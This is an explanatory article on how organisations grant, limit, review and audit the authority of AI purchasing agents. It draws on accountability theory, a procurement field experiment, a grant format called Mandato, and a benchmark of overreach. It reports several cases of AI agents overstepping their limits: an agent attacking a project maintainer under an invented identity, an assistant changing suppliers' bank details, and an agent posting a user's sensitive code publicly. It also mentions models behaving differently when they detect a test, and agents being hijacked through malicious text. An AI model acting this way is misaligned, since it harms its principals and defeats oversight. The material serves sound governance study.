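# Governing AI agents with limited authority: how to keep them accountable and still responsive

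## What it means to give an AI agent limited authority

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with little step-by-step direction from a person. It acts through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's ordering system. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which turns an instruction in ordinary language into a series of actions. Organisations use agents to buy goods, write code and deal with correspondence. As with employees and officials, they have to work out how much to let an agent decide alone, and how to discover bad decisions and put them right.

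This problem is less severe with ordinary software. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) contrasts conventional applications, which run a fairly stable set of operations through workflows that their developers defined in advance, with agents, which choose among actions, form intermediate plans, adapt to new observations and hand parts of the work to other systems. A payroll program that has paid wages correctly for a year will most likely pay them correctly next month, but an agent may meet an untested situation and respond with a sequence of steps that nobody wrote.

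An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its deployer is the organisation that puts it to work and configures what it can access. The principal and deployer are often the same, but not always. For example, when a traveller uses a travel company's booking agent, the traveller is the principal for that trip and the travel company is the deployer.

In an invented example, a company that makes laboratory furniture uses an agent to place 1,000 purchase orders a month. The agent reads stock levels and staff requests, compares suppliers' prices and delivery times, picks a supplier and sends the order. Most orders are for screws, packaging and printer paper, but a few dozen are for steel and timber and cost tens of thousands of dollars. The company is both principal and deployer, and its head of purchasing, who used to run a team of human buyers, supervises the agent.

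### Capability and authority

The purchasing agent's capability is everything it could technically do. With a login to the ordering system and a company payment card, it could buy a car. Its authority is what the company has permitted it to do. The company might let it order goods on the stock list from approved suppliers for up to $5,000 an order, and require it to check with the head of purchasing before placing a more expensive order. If the agent orders outside those limits, it oversteps its authority, even if the company is later glad to have the goods.

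An agent's authority has several dimensions, so there may be no single measure of how much it has. Shajari counts one set of permissions as narrower than another only if it is no more permissive in any respect, which means that some pairs cannot be ranked. If the company raises the agent's limit to $8,000 but removes half the suppliers from its list, the new permissions are neither broader nor narrower than the old ones.

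Handing over authority also differs from dividing up work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as transferring authority and responsibility along with the task, and therefore as bringing accountability for the outcome. "Accountability" needs a definition, because people use the word for almost anything they approve of in an institution.

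### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body entitled to an explanation of the actor's conduct. The actor is obliged to explain and justify that conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Several writers on AI have since adopted this definition.

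Suppose the purchasing agent paid twice the usual price for steel in March. The head of purchasing is the actor and the finance director is the forum. The account is the order records and the reasons for the purchase. The finance director asks why there was only one quotation, concludes that nobody had told the agent to get more, and bars the agent from buying steel until the head of purchasing has fixed the instructions.

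Scholars have disputed whether the last element belongs in the definition, since reporting and debate might be enough. Bovens held that the possibility of a sanction, even one the forum never uses, distinguishes accountability from simply providing information. He preferred the broader word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries get people redress without being able to punish anyone. On this definition, a complete log of all 1,000 orders provides transparency, but it makes no one accountable unless someone has the job of reading it and the power to act on it. The forum need not be the principal. Bovens's examples are courts and professional associations, and the furniture company might also have to explain itself to a tax inspector.

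An AI agent can supply much of the information that accountability requires, but the actor who answers for its conduct has to be a person or an organisation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that much of today's AI fails every part of the test for accountability, because people cannot question it, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. The first claim looks too strong for agents that run on language models, which will at least produce an answer when someone asks why they bought the steel, though that answer may not be the true reason. The claim about sanctions is much harder to dispute. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) observes that nobody can sue an AI system or imprison it, and that it cannot feel remorse. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reaches a similar position for government offices, proposing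 that AI support the moral agency of individual officials without holding any moral status itself.

Nguyen and colleagues examined an incident that shows what can go wrong when nobody takes up that role. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that anyone can run, attacked the maintainer of an open-source project after its proposed code was rejected. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the software was the only actor anyone could point to. The paper describes accountability in such arrangements as unachievable "regardless of effort". As the paper acknowledges, this holds only while the arrangement stays the same. A company changes the arrangement by naming a person who is answerable for the agent before switching it on.

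Naming one person does not remove what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty outsiders have in working out who contributed what to a decision. The developer of the model, the employee who wrote the limits, the colleague who asked for the steel and the supplier who misdescribed it may all have contributed to a bad steel order. Practical responses in Bovens's account include holding the whole organisation accountable for the result, or starting with the person at the top and letting that person deal with subordinates. Under the first approach, a wronged supplier would go to the company. Under the second, the board would go to the head of purchasing. How far the law supports either approach depends on agency law, the rules on acting for someone else.

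Accountability has uses beyond blame. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys the idea across several disciplines and finds two purposes that apply to software as well as to people: controlling those who act for others and learning from what went wrong. It also lists four remedies from earlier work on public services: correcting the error, compensating the victim, sanctioning those responsible and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. Only sanctioning requires someone who minds being punished. The company can cancel the steel order, repay whoever lost money and change the agent's instructions even if the agent has nothing to lose.

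Accountability has a drawback, though. Cranefield and Oren cite the political scientists March and Olsen, who found that people who expect to answer for their conduct grow more cautious about change and take fewer risks. Cranefield and Oren think rational software could escape this effect, and perhaps it could. But the head of purchasing, who has to answer for the software, is a person, and can make the agent overly cautious by setting its limits too tight.

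### Responsiveness

Responsiveness is how quickly and how well an agent acts on what its principal now wants and on changed circumstances. An agent can do one and fail at the other. If the company decides on Monday to stop buying from a supplier with a bad safety record, and the agent keeps sending that supplier orders until Friday because they are the cheapest, the agent is unresponsive to its principal. If a storm closes the port where the steel arrives, and the agent keeps placing the usual order with the usual importer, it is following its principal's last instruction but not responding to the change in circumstances.

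Changed circumstances can also undermine the permission itself. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested and authorised on certain assumptions about how volatile and liquid the market would be. A severe disruption can make those assumptions false, which removes the grounds for trusting the agent with live trades even though its model, strategy and login stay the same.

"What the principal wants" is also hard to define. Gruber (1986), in *Controlling Bureaucracies*, noted that everyone wants a "responsive" school administration but means something different by it. Parents want administrators to consult them about the curriculum, teachers want due process in personnel decisions, and the mayor wants a superintendent who coordinates with other city agencies. Similarly, the furniture company's workshop wants timber tomorrow, while its finance department wants it cheap.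 Unless someone has decided whose wishes count, the agent will look unresponsive to one of them whatever it does.

Bovens distinguishes responsiveness from accountability because responding to people's needs informs a decision before it is made, while accounting for the decision comes afterward. An agent can have one without the other. Gruber makes a related point about officials who happen to do what citizens want. Citizens may welcome the result, but they have not controlled it. Likewise, if an AI agent makes good purchases for a year and no one checks them, the people it buys for may welcome the results but have not controlled them.

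Measures that improve accountability can reduce responsiveness. Gruber gives the example of a police radar gun that makes a permanent record of every speeding car. The record stops officers from letting off prominent people or those who offer bribes, but it also stops them from letting off a driver who is rushing a sick friend to hospital. A rule that the purchasing agent must never pay more than $40 for a given part has the same drawback. It blocks padded prices, but during a shortage it may stop the production line because the part costs $42.

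### The Friedrich–Finer dispute

Political scientists debated this trade-off in the early 1940s, with Franklin Roosevelt's fast-growing civil service in mind. Carl Friedrich of Harvard published an essay on administrative responsibility in 1940, and Herman Finer replied in 1941.

Friedrich rejected as a fiction the older doctrine that legislatures make policy and officials merely carry it out. In a line that Gruber quotes, he described public policy as a continuous process, "the formulation of which is inseparable from its execution". He thought that officials make policy when they apply a law to cases its drafters never imagined, and that legislators mostly lack the knowledge to supervise them. He therefore trusted officials to restrain themselves through professional standards, the opinion of expert colleagues, and the habit of anticipating how superiors and the public would react.

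Finer rejected Friedrich's view. The servants of the public "are not to decide their own course", he wrote, and elected representatives should direct them "to the most minute degree that is technically feasible". He thought a sense of responsibility was not enough without sanctions to back it. In *Administrative Responsibility in Democratic Government* (1941), Finer remarked that he and Friedrich took radically different positions although they agreed on most of the facts, so the dispute was mainly about whose judgement should prevail. Jackson (2009), in *Responsibility versus accountability in the Friedrich‐Finer debate*, describes the debate as a contrast between obeying orders and acting on one's own judgement of the greater good.

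*Carl Friedrich's Path to "Totalitarianism"* (Turner, 2023), a hostile but documented account, describes how Friedrich wrongly predicted that Germany would remain a constitutional democracy with its professional civil service as the backbone. In 1937 he admitted that the National Socialists "make me look like a fool". Professional standards evidently offer little protection once the wrong people are giving the orders. Finer's position also has a weakness, in the words "technically feasible". Elected officials delegate, as Gruber says, because they lack the time and specialised competence to make every decision themselves. A head of purchasing who dictated every order in detail would be doing the buying rather than delegating it.

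Most real arrangements fall between the two, and Gruber classifies them by how tightly a superior constrains the procedure by which subordinates decide and the substance of what they decide. With tight constraints on both, the purchasing agent only reorders fixed quantities from fixed suppliers, while with loose constraints on both, it chooses what to buy and how. The company could instead require three quotations for every purchase but leave the choice of goods open, or set a budget and a minimum stock level but leave the method open. The last option gives the agent the most room to cope with a closed port, but also the most room to meet the target in a way the company would strongly object to.

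### Why safeguards on staff do not carry over whole

Companies can give human buyers considerable discretion because many other things restrain them. Shajari lists supervision, approval requirements, separation of duties, professional obligation, performance incentives and the prospect of losing money, a job or a reputation. Some of these restraints can be built into software. Separation of duties, for example, can become a rule that a second party must approve what the agent proposes. The rest have no straightforward equivalent, because an agent has no wages, professional licence or career to lose.

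A rival view relies on inner restraint, as Friedrich did, but expects training to produce it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that a well-aligned AI system pursues its objectives because training has in some sense made them its own, whereas a human official needs rewards and punishments, and that this is a real improvement. The argument depends on the system being reliably aligned, which is hard for a deployer to establish. Tomašev and colleagues think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they also point out that designers can specify a goal badly, that systems exploit loopholes in the goals they receive, and that models in controlled experiments have behaved differently when they detected a test. For example, an agent rewarded for low prices may fully adopt low prices as its own objective and buy steel that breaks in use.

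Human staff also object to some instructions. Organisation theorists call the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them the "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues argue that current AI systems have a broad one, since a model tends to comply unless a request violates a definite prohibition. When one agent passes work to another, and that one to a third, a small misunderstanding can pass through the whole chain. In a chain of human clerks, someone would probably question an order for four tonnes of printer paper for a furniture company.

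Speed makes this worse. Human buyers work at roughly the pace of the person supervising them, but the agent could send a month's 1,000 orders in an afternoon. Managers call the number of workers one person can effectively supervise the "span of control". Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents one person can oversee, given that overseers tire and make mistakes. They give no number and expect it to vary with the task. A supervisor who copes well at first may also be approving orders with little scrutiny months later. Nguyen and colleagues, drawing partly on interviews with 27 AI professionals, distinguish this slower erosion of accountability from overload in the moment.

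The usual ways of building trust work less well for AI agents because agents can be copied and updated. If the company runs twenty copies of the agent, one for each warehouse, and the agent misreads a supplier's discount terms, the mistake appears in all twenty at once, and removing one copy leaves the same fault in the other nineteen. Updates also make a good record less informative than it would be for a human buyer. Shajari notes that a change of model, instructions, tools or stored memory can alter an agent's conduct while its identity and credentials remain the same. An agent's ten months without a mistake may therefore tell an employer little if the provider replaced its model last night.

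Some of the differences favour the agent. It takes no kickbacks, it can record every step, and the company can stop it mid-task without a disciplinary hearing. A correction also reaches all twenty copies as fast as the error did. The company therefore has to design in some of the restraint that its human buyers already had, but these differences give it some new ways to do so.

These mechanisms would apply to an order from the purchasing agent in roughly the following sequence. The grant records what the agent may do, for whom, within what limits and until when, and so determines whether it may place the order. Certain orders also need prior approval from a person or another system. Expiry ends the agent's authority on a set date, so someone must decide whether to renew it. In an audit, someone other than whoever acted examines the records and results afterwards. Suspension removes some or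 all of the agent's authority when an audit or an alarm gives cause. Legal responsibility determines who must answer, and pay, for harm that the other mechanisms failed to prevent.

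## When a check is worth the delay it causes

Prior approval slows an agent more directly than the other mechanisms do, because each proposed action must wait until someone has reviewed it. A simple numerical model can help show when the check is worth the wait. The numbers here are illustrative, and a real company would have to measure its own.

Suppose the furniture company's agent gets one order in a hundred wrong, for example by choosing the wrong part or a dishonest supplier. A reviewer looks at each order before it goes out and stops some of the wrong ones. Let p be the chance that an order is wrong, d the catch rate (the share of wrong orders that the reviewer stops) and L the loss from a wrong order that gets through. On average a check saves p × d × L, so it is worth doing when that exceeds the cost of checking.

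L covers only the loss the company cannot undo. If a supplier will take back $6,000 of standard steel for a 15% fee, L is $900. If the supplier has already cut the steel to an odd size and nobody else wants it, L is close to $6,000.

A check has three costs. Suppose the reviewer's time costs $5 and the delay costs $8 on average, because the workshop waits for parts or a quoted price lapses. Reviewers also refuse some good orders. If they refuse 2% of good orders and each refusal costs $100 to sort out, that adds about $2, for a total of about $15.

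If a check costs $15 and the chance that an order is wrong, p, is 1%, a reviewer who catches nine in ten wrong orders is worth using when a wrong order would lose the company more than about $1,670 (15 divided by 0.01 × 0.9). If the reviewer catches only two in ten, the loss must be above $7,500. An unreturnable $5,000 order is therefore worth checking only with the more careful reviewer, who prevents an average loss of $45 per check, compared with $10 for the other.

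Delay makes up more than half of the cost. If faster answers halved the delay cost to $4, the careful reviewer would be worth using for losses above about $1,220. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a related way to save time, in which an agent keeps searching for a missing answer while its question waits for a person. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the combined cost of the person's answer and the expected wait. The purchasing agent could ask the workshop how thick a steel sheet should be and keep looking through the drawings while it waits.

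Decision theorists have used rules of this kind since at least the 1970s. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of the review divided by the loss the fault would cause. That version assumes the review catches every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review, including any the reviewer introduces. If 1% of the company's orders were wrong, a reviewer who caught nine in ten of them but spoiled one good order in a hundred would raise the share of wrong orders to 1.09%.

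A single approval threshold will therefore not suit every purchase. A rule requiring a person to approve everything above $5,000 would delay a $9,000 order of screws that the supplier would take back, but let through a $4,000 order of custom-cut glass that could not be returned. The company needs only a rough estimate of p. If $6,000 is at stake and the reviewer is careful, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.3%, so the decision is the same whether the true rate is 1% or 2%.

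### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each order separately, but an agent's errors tend to come in groups. If the agent misreads a supplier's discount terms and spoils forty orders in a row, catching the first could save the other thirty-nine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows. If harm didn't grow this way and all actions were identical, the cheapest policy would be to review either everything or nothing, but the growth can make it best to review a sample. In one example, the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and the best share to review is about a fifth. The model is conceptual, its figures aren't estimated from data, and it generously assumes that review removes all the harm. Still, it gives a good reason to review some cheap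 orders too.

A reviewer can also miss errors because it makes the same ones as the agent. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's offices, and a second agent acted as its chief executive and approved its financial decisions. The second agent refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both of those gave up all the revenue. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thought they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Requiring the first agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more than the second agent's review. Anthropic changed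 many things at once and had no control group, so the project cannot show how much each change contributed.

Reviewers' attention is also limited. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that review gets worse when requests for approval come too often or under time pressure. For example, the head of purchasing might catch nine in ten wrong orders when checking 50 orders a month, but only two in ten when checking all 1,000. Sending the cheap orders for approval would then weaken the check on the expensive ones, and the $15 does not include that harm.

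Finally, L includes only the company's losses. Suppose the agent buys a defective gas fitting, and it injures a technician at a customer's laboratory. If the harm costs $10,000 and the company bears $1,000 of that, the careful check saves the company $9 and looks like a waste of money. It saves $90 if we count everyone's losses. Legal liability can narrow this gap by making the company pay for more of the harm.

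### Formal and real authority

Checking can also change the behaviour of whoever is being checked. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A head of purchasing who signs every order has formal authority over all of them, but if there is no time to compare suppliers, whoever prepared the order has real authority over it.

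In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects whose merits neither knows at first. Each can put effort into finding out, and the superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who succeeds picks their own preferred project, whatever the subordinate proposed. Otherwise, the superior approves the subordinate's proposal, because picking blindly could be disastrous.

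The subordinate's research therefore affects the outcome only when the superior's own investigation has failed, which happens with probability 1 − E. If the subordinate gains a private benefit b from their preferred project, the expected return to successful research is (1 − E) × b. The subordinate therefore has less reason to do research when the superior investigates more.

If the superior gives up the right to overrule, the return rises to (1 − βE) × b, where β is the fraction of b that the subordinate would get from the superior's favourite project anyway. If E is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the return goes from 0.4b to 0.7b, so the subordinate works harder. But the subordinate will sometimes choose a project that the superior knows to be worse. Aghion and Tirole conclude that superiors should hand over decisions that matter relatively little to them, where they can trust the subordinate and where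 they have little expertise.

Checks reduce initiative when nobody knows the right choice in advance. When both sides already know what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, Aghion and Tirole note that more scrutiny simply improves behaviour. Second-guessing a human buyer's every choice of supplier therefore reduces initiative, but checking whether the buyer has paid a relative does not.

They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior can stop the project later, at a cost. The superior intervenes only when the gain from stopping the project exceeds that cost. This arrangement suits an order that the company can cancel for $50 within a day much better than an order for steel that the supplier starts cutting immediately.

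### Does an AI agent lose initiative?

The subordinate's private benefit includes perks, new skills and the chance to impress an employer, none of which applies to an AI agent. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt the model by assuming that an AI has no significant cost of effort once it is built. On that assumption, the head of purchasing could reject fifty of the agent's proposals without making it prepare the next one less carefully.

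In Aghion and Tirole's original model, a firm does best when its managers have slightly too many people to supervise, because a busy manager cannot interfere much and the subordinates know it. If interference does not discourage subordinates, overloading their manager has no such benefit and only makes supervision worse.

But the companies that supply agents do have motives. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study a supplier who privately chooses which language model to use and how much computation to use, while the client sees only the quality of the result. In their model, the supplier switches to a different technology once its share of the reward passes a threshold. A vendor that collects a flat fee for each order would be tempted to use a cheap model and give it little time. Tomašev and colleagues also expect hidden objectives to become a bigger concern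 as agents working for different people and organisations deal with one another.

Instructions can give an agent something like a private interest too. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had language models play a text game in which an agent could keep a small reward or pay to uncover a hazard threatening another agent's decision. Malenfant varied the cost of uncovering the hazard and the agent's share of the team's reward, then calculated the point at which a self-interested player would switch. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid just below that point and always paid just above it. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying lowered its own reward, and Claude Opus 4.8 paid in 46.3%. All three models understood the payoffs perfectly when tested, so poor arithmetic does not explain the difference.

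These results depended on the set-up. In a version where the other player's behaviour was not fixed in advance, even Fable 5 stopped looking as the cost of looking rose. The game also gave every payoff as a number. A purchasing agent's instructions would rarely do this, though an instruction to minimise computing costs might have a similar effect. Malenfant did not test whether the prospect of being overruled makes a model do less work, so we don't know from this experiment whether that part of the theory applies to models.

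A reviewer can still lose initiative. Athey and colleagues describe people who "fall asleep at the wheel" because the AI is usually right, and in their model this happens even when the person has the final say. If the AI finds the best option 95% of the time and the person shares the company's aims, the return to the person's own research falls to a twentieth of what it would be without the AI. It may therefore be rational for a reviewer to stop looking. In one of the paper's worked cases, the AI decides and the person's interests match the company's. Adding an AI that is right half the time then lowers the company's expected return by a quarter compared with having no AI, because the person works half as hard.

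The theory's account of information applies fully to AI agents. An uninformed superior approves whatever is proposed, and Aghion and Tirole show that urgency makes a superficial review more likely. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system can acquire real authority by choosing which options a manager sees and how it presents them. If the purchasing agent lists three steel suppliers and leaves out the best one, the head of purchasing can reject all three without learning that a better one exists.

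### The Punjab experiment

A large field experiment in Pakistan tested what happens when officials need less approval. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the government of Punjab and about 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought goods for government offices in education, health, agriculture and public works. The study tracked more than 20,000 purchases of 25 kinds of generic goods, such as paper, pens and cleaning products, over two years. Prices varied widely at the start, with officers paying from 3.5 to 115 rupees for pens worth about 25.

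Before the experiment, an officer would choose a supplier, take delivery and then send the paperwork to the district's Accountant General, a monitor from a separate agency. The supplier got paid only when the monitor was satisfied. The monitor's influence came mainly from the power to delay payment by repeatedly asking for more documents.

The researchers randomly assigned offices to four groups. In the autonomy group, each officer received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash to spend without the monitor's prior approval. For other purchases, officers and monitors received a fixed list of the documents the monitor could require. In the pay group, a committee ranked officers by value for money and awarded bonuses of up to two months' salary to three quarters of them. A third group got both treatments and a control group got neither. The bonuses began in the first year and the extra autonomy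 in the second.

Autonomy lowered prices by about 9%, with no detectable change in the quality or quantity of goods. Bonuses alone lowered them by about 3%, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. To compare similar goods, they adjusted prices for each item's features and visited offices at random to check that officers had recorded those features correctly. Autonomy also did not lead to more scandalously expensive purchases. If anything, prices at the top of the range fell.

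The benefit of autonomy depended on how much the monitor delayed purchases. Government budgets lapse at the end of June, so Bandiera and colleagues used the share of purchases approved in that month as a sign of delay. Where the share was below 22%, autonomy had no effect on prices. Where monitors delayed more, it saved around 15%, according to VoxDev's *Autonomy* (2020), a summary of the study. Bonuses, by contrast, cut prices by about 6% under prompt monitors and had no effect where monitors left more than 48% of approvals until June, presumably because an officer waiting for a signature can do little to earn a bonus.

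The evidence for the average result is stronger than the evidence for this difference between slow and prompt monitors. The researchers added that comparison after talking to participants, so it was not in the analysis plan they had registered in advance. The late rush of approvals might also have occurred because officers submitted their paperwork late, though the pattern held when the researchers accounted for this. Data on delays also support their interpretation, since autonomy made long waits less common and the longest waits shrank only under the slow monitors.

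### Monitors have failings of their own

In Bandiera and colleagues' model, both the officer and the monitor can be good or bad, where "bad" covers laziness as well as corruption. Simpler accounts of supervision assume that the monitor wants what the organisation wants. To illustrate the model in a diagram, they chose the following prices for an item that costs at least 100.

| | No monitor | Good monitor | Bad monitor |
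|---|---|---|---|
| Good officer | 100 | 100 | 135 |
| Bad officer | 123 | 113 | 138 |

Good monitors restrain bad officers. A bad monitor raises the price even when the officer is good, by demanding a bribe or by paying suppliers so late that they charge more. Two bad officials cost more than one because each takes a cut. At these prices, if half the officers are bad, monitoring lowers the average price only when fewer than about one monitor in six is bad. If half the monitors are also bad, removing the monitors lowers the average price from 121.5 to 111.5.

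A monitor can cause waste without being corrupt. Officers in Punjab were far more likely to say that incomplete documents would seriously damage their careers than that overpaying would. Someone who approves an AI agent's orders could easily have similarly lopsided incentives, because they have to explain a bad $5,000 order, while a week's delay to fifty good orders may go unnoticed. If the average cost of delay rises from $8 to $40, the careful reviewer in the earlier model is worth using only for losses above about $5,220.

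People may also hold on to approval powers for too long. *The Lure of Authority* (2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants often kept authority when giving it up would have earned them more money. Those in control worked harder than was worthwhile, while many subordinates did too little despite a financial reason to do more. A company should therefore be cautious about letting its head of purchasing decide alone whether to keep approving everything.

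### How far the result transfers to AI agents

A supplier who has to wait for payment charges more, whether a person or an AI agent placed the order. A fixed list of what a reviewer may demand would also help an AI agent, which could have the documents ready at the start.

However, much of the saving in Punjab came from officers' effort. Officers with more autonomy spent 16% more time on procurement, and Bandiera and colleagues roughly estimate that this extra time accounts for 62% of the price reduction under slow monitors. An AI agent that already compares every supplier has no similar room to increase its effort. A company that stops requiring approval for such an agent's purchases would probably save less than Punjab did, and most of the saving would come from shorter waits.

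The officers' new freedom was also limited. They were buying cheap, standard goods, and the cash was only about a tenth of an average officer's budget. Auditors could still examine that spending after the year ended. The result therefore supports removing a slow, discretionary veto from small purchases when other controls remain, but it provides little evidence about large or unusual ones.

The Punjab experiment's findings on the risk of large losses may be the least applicable to AI agents. Hundreds of different officers made the purchases in Punjab, so one officer's bad judgement affected only one office, whereas copies of a single AI model would share the same faults. A year without scandals among the officers is therefore weak evidence that an AI agent would avoid them. The experiment was also too short to show whether greater autonomy would eventually attract less honest officers, a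 possibility that VoxDev raises. The nearest equivalent for AI might be suppliers learning to manipulate the agent.

An AI reviewer can answer in seconds, so it would avoid Punjab's problem. Suppose it costs $1 an order, including the cost of any good orders it refuses, but catches only two in ten wrong orders because it shares the purchasing agent's blind spots. It is still worth using when a wrong order would lose more than $500, whereas the careful human is worth using only above $1,670. Above $2,000, the human is the better choice because the extra mistakes they catch are worth more than the extra $14 per order.

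## Writing and enforcing the limits of an agent's authority

A company that reviews only some of its agent's orders has to specify in the grant of authority which orders it will review and what the agent may do with the rest. Deployers in a hurry tend to skip this step. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards agency, describes people sharing their own passwords with agents as common.

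*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical incident in which a team short of time lets a procurement assistant use an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the assistant has bought goods outside company policy, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details while tidying up data. An account with such broad permissions would allow all of these actions.

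*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between permissions, grants and approvals, which people tend to confuse. A permission covers one specific operation, such as reading the stock list. A grant gives the agent part of the user's authority under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive operation or of an extension to the grant.

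### The fields of a grant

Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a form of grant that software can check and a lawyer can read. Racioppi calls it a mandate, after the civil-law contract under which one person acts in another's name. In symbols it is M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ). The purchasing agent's mandate might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| id: identifier | Mandate 14 |
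| P: principal | The furniture company, through its head of purchasing |
| A: agent | The agent's cryptographic key, its installed software and its model version |
| Σ: scope | The four permissions in the next table |
| Γ: conditions | Weekdays, 6 a.m. to 8 p.m., to supply the workshop and offices |
| V: validity | 1 January to 31 March |
| D: delegation | May pass on requests for quotations, through at most two further agents |
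| σ: signature | The head of purchasing's digital signature |

Each permission in the scope names a tool, limits the details of the call, sets an oversight class and may add a quota. The class "automatic" lets a matching action go ahead, "confirm" holds it until a person confirms it, and "forbid" refuses it but records the attempt.

| Tool | Limits on parameters | Oversight class | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
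| Request a quotation | Approved suppliers | Automatic | 200 a day |
| Place an order | Approved suppliers; item codes for screws, packaging and paper; up to $10,000 | Automatic | $150,000 a month |
| Place an order | Approved suppliers; item codes for steel, timber and glass; up to $60,000 | Confirm | $400,000 a month |
| Change a supplier's bank details | None | Forbid | None |

Unlike a single price threshold, these limits let the agent order $9,000 of returnable screws on its own but require it to ask before ordering $4,000 of custom-cut glass.

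The quota caps the agent's unattended spending at $150,000. With only the $10,000 limit on each order, an agent that places 1,000 orders a month could spend $10 million without breaking a rule. Racioppi assumes that someone may take control of an agent by feeding it malicious text. At worst, the attacker would then use everything the mandate allows, so the company should choose a quota that limits the loss to an amount it could bear.

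Limits on parameters are only as reliable as the information they apply to. If the order form had a "returnable" box for the agent to fill in, an agent that misread the supplier's terms would get past the limit by mistake. Item codes from the company's own catalogue are safer, because the agent cannot change what a code refers to.

The agent field includes the model version, so a mandate for one version need not cover the next. This lets the company review the mandate when its provider replaces the model. The signature covers all the other fields, so nobody can raise a limit without a new signature. It also shows who decided that a kind of order could go out unattended, which a finance director would want to know after a bad order.

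When the agent tries to act, software compares the attempt with the mandate. If an automatic permission matches, the action goes ahead. If only a "confirm" permission matches, a person decides. Any other attempt fails. This order of checking can mislead whoever writes the mandate, because under Racioppi's formula a "forbid" line does not override an "automatic" one. Suppose the head of purchasing adds a line forbidding orders from a supplier but forgets to take that supplier off the approved list. The automatic permission still matches, so the agent can keep ordering from it.

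### Why the rule language is simple

A Mandato rule can require that a value equal another value, appear in a fixed list, fall within a numeric range, start with certain characters, or be present or absent. Racioppi deliberately left out the features of a full programming language. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it will finish. If the company wrote its limits as a program, the head of purchasing would be signing one whose effects nobody could fully check, and the company would need further controls on the program itself. Each Mandato condition has a one-line explanation and takes a predictable time to evaluate.

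The language is too simple for the company to write "pay no more than 10% above the average of the last three orders", so someone would have to work out that figure for each item and keep it up to date. Racioppi plans to count how many of the limits that trial customers want the language can express, and to extend it where it cannot.

No language model takes part in the decision either. A model could interpret vaguer rules, but it could also misinterpret them. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites a test of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The system uses a model to classify actions, and in deliberately ambiguous scenarios it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, a separate failure that a simpler rule language would not fix.

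### Limits in instructions and limits in software

The company could instead put its limits into the agent's instructions, telling it to order only from approved suppliers and to ask before buying steel. Instructions are easy to write and can cover things that no fixed rule captures, such as "avoid suppliers who would embarrass us", but they work only if the model follows them.

Mandato enforces its limits outside the model. A program called a proxy sits between the agent and its tools, which accept connections only from the proxy. The agent and the tools need no changes, because the proxy uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The proxy blocks the action if the mandate is missing, has expired or has an invalid signature.

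Mandato is still being built, and Racioppi offers a plan for testing it but no results. One target is that 95% of automatic checks should each add no more than a twentieth of the time a tool typically takes. Even a perfect version would enforce only the limits someone had written down. If the agent ordered four tonnes of printer paper from an approved supplier for $4,000, the order would meet every condition and go out.

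AuthorizationBench, published in October 2026, tests what agents do when instructions are the only limit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. For each case, they recorded the instruction, what would count as finishing the job and which actions would overstep it. They then varied the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent to produce 286 tasks, from office work to healthcare. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code on the forum under the user's name.

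The researchers ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools. In the simulated environment, the agent could technically take the forbidden actions, but there was always a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user answered the agent's questions but otherwise did not intervene.

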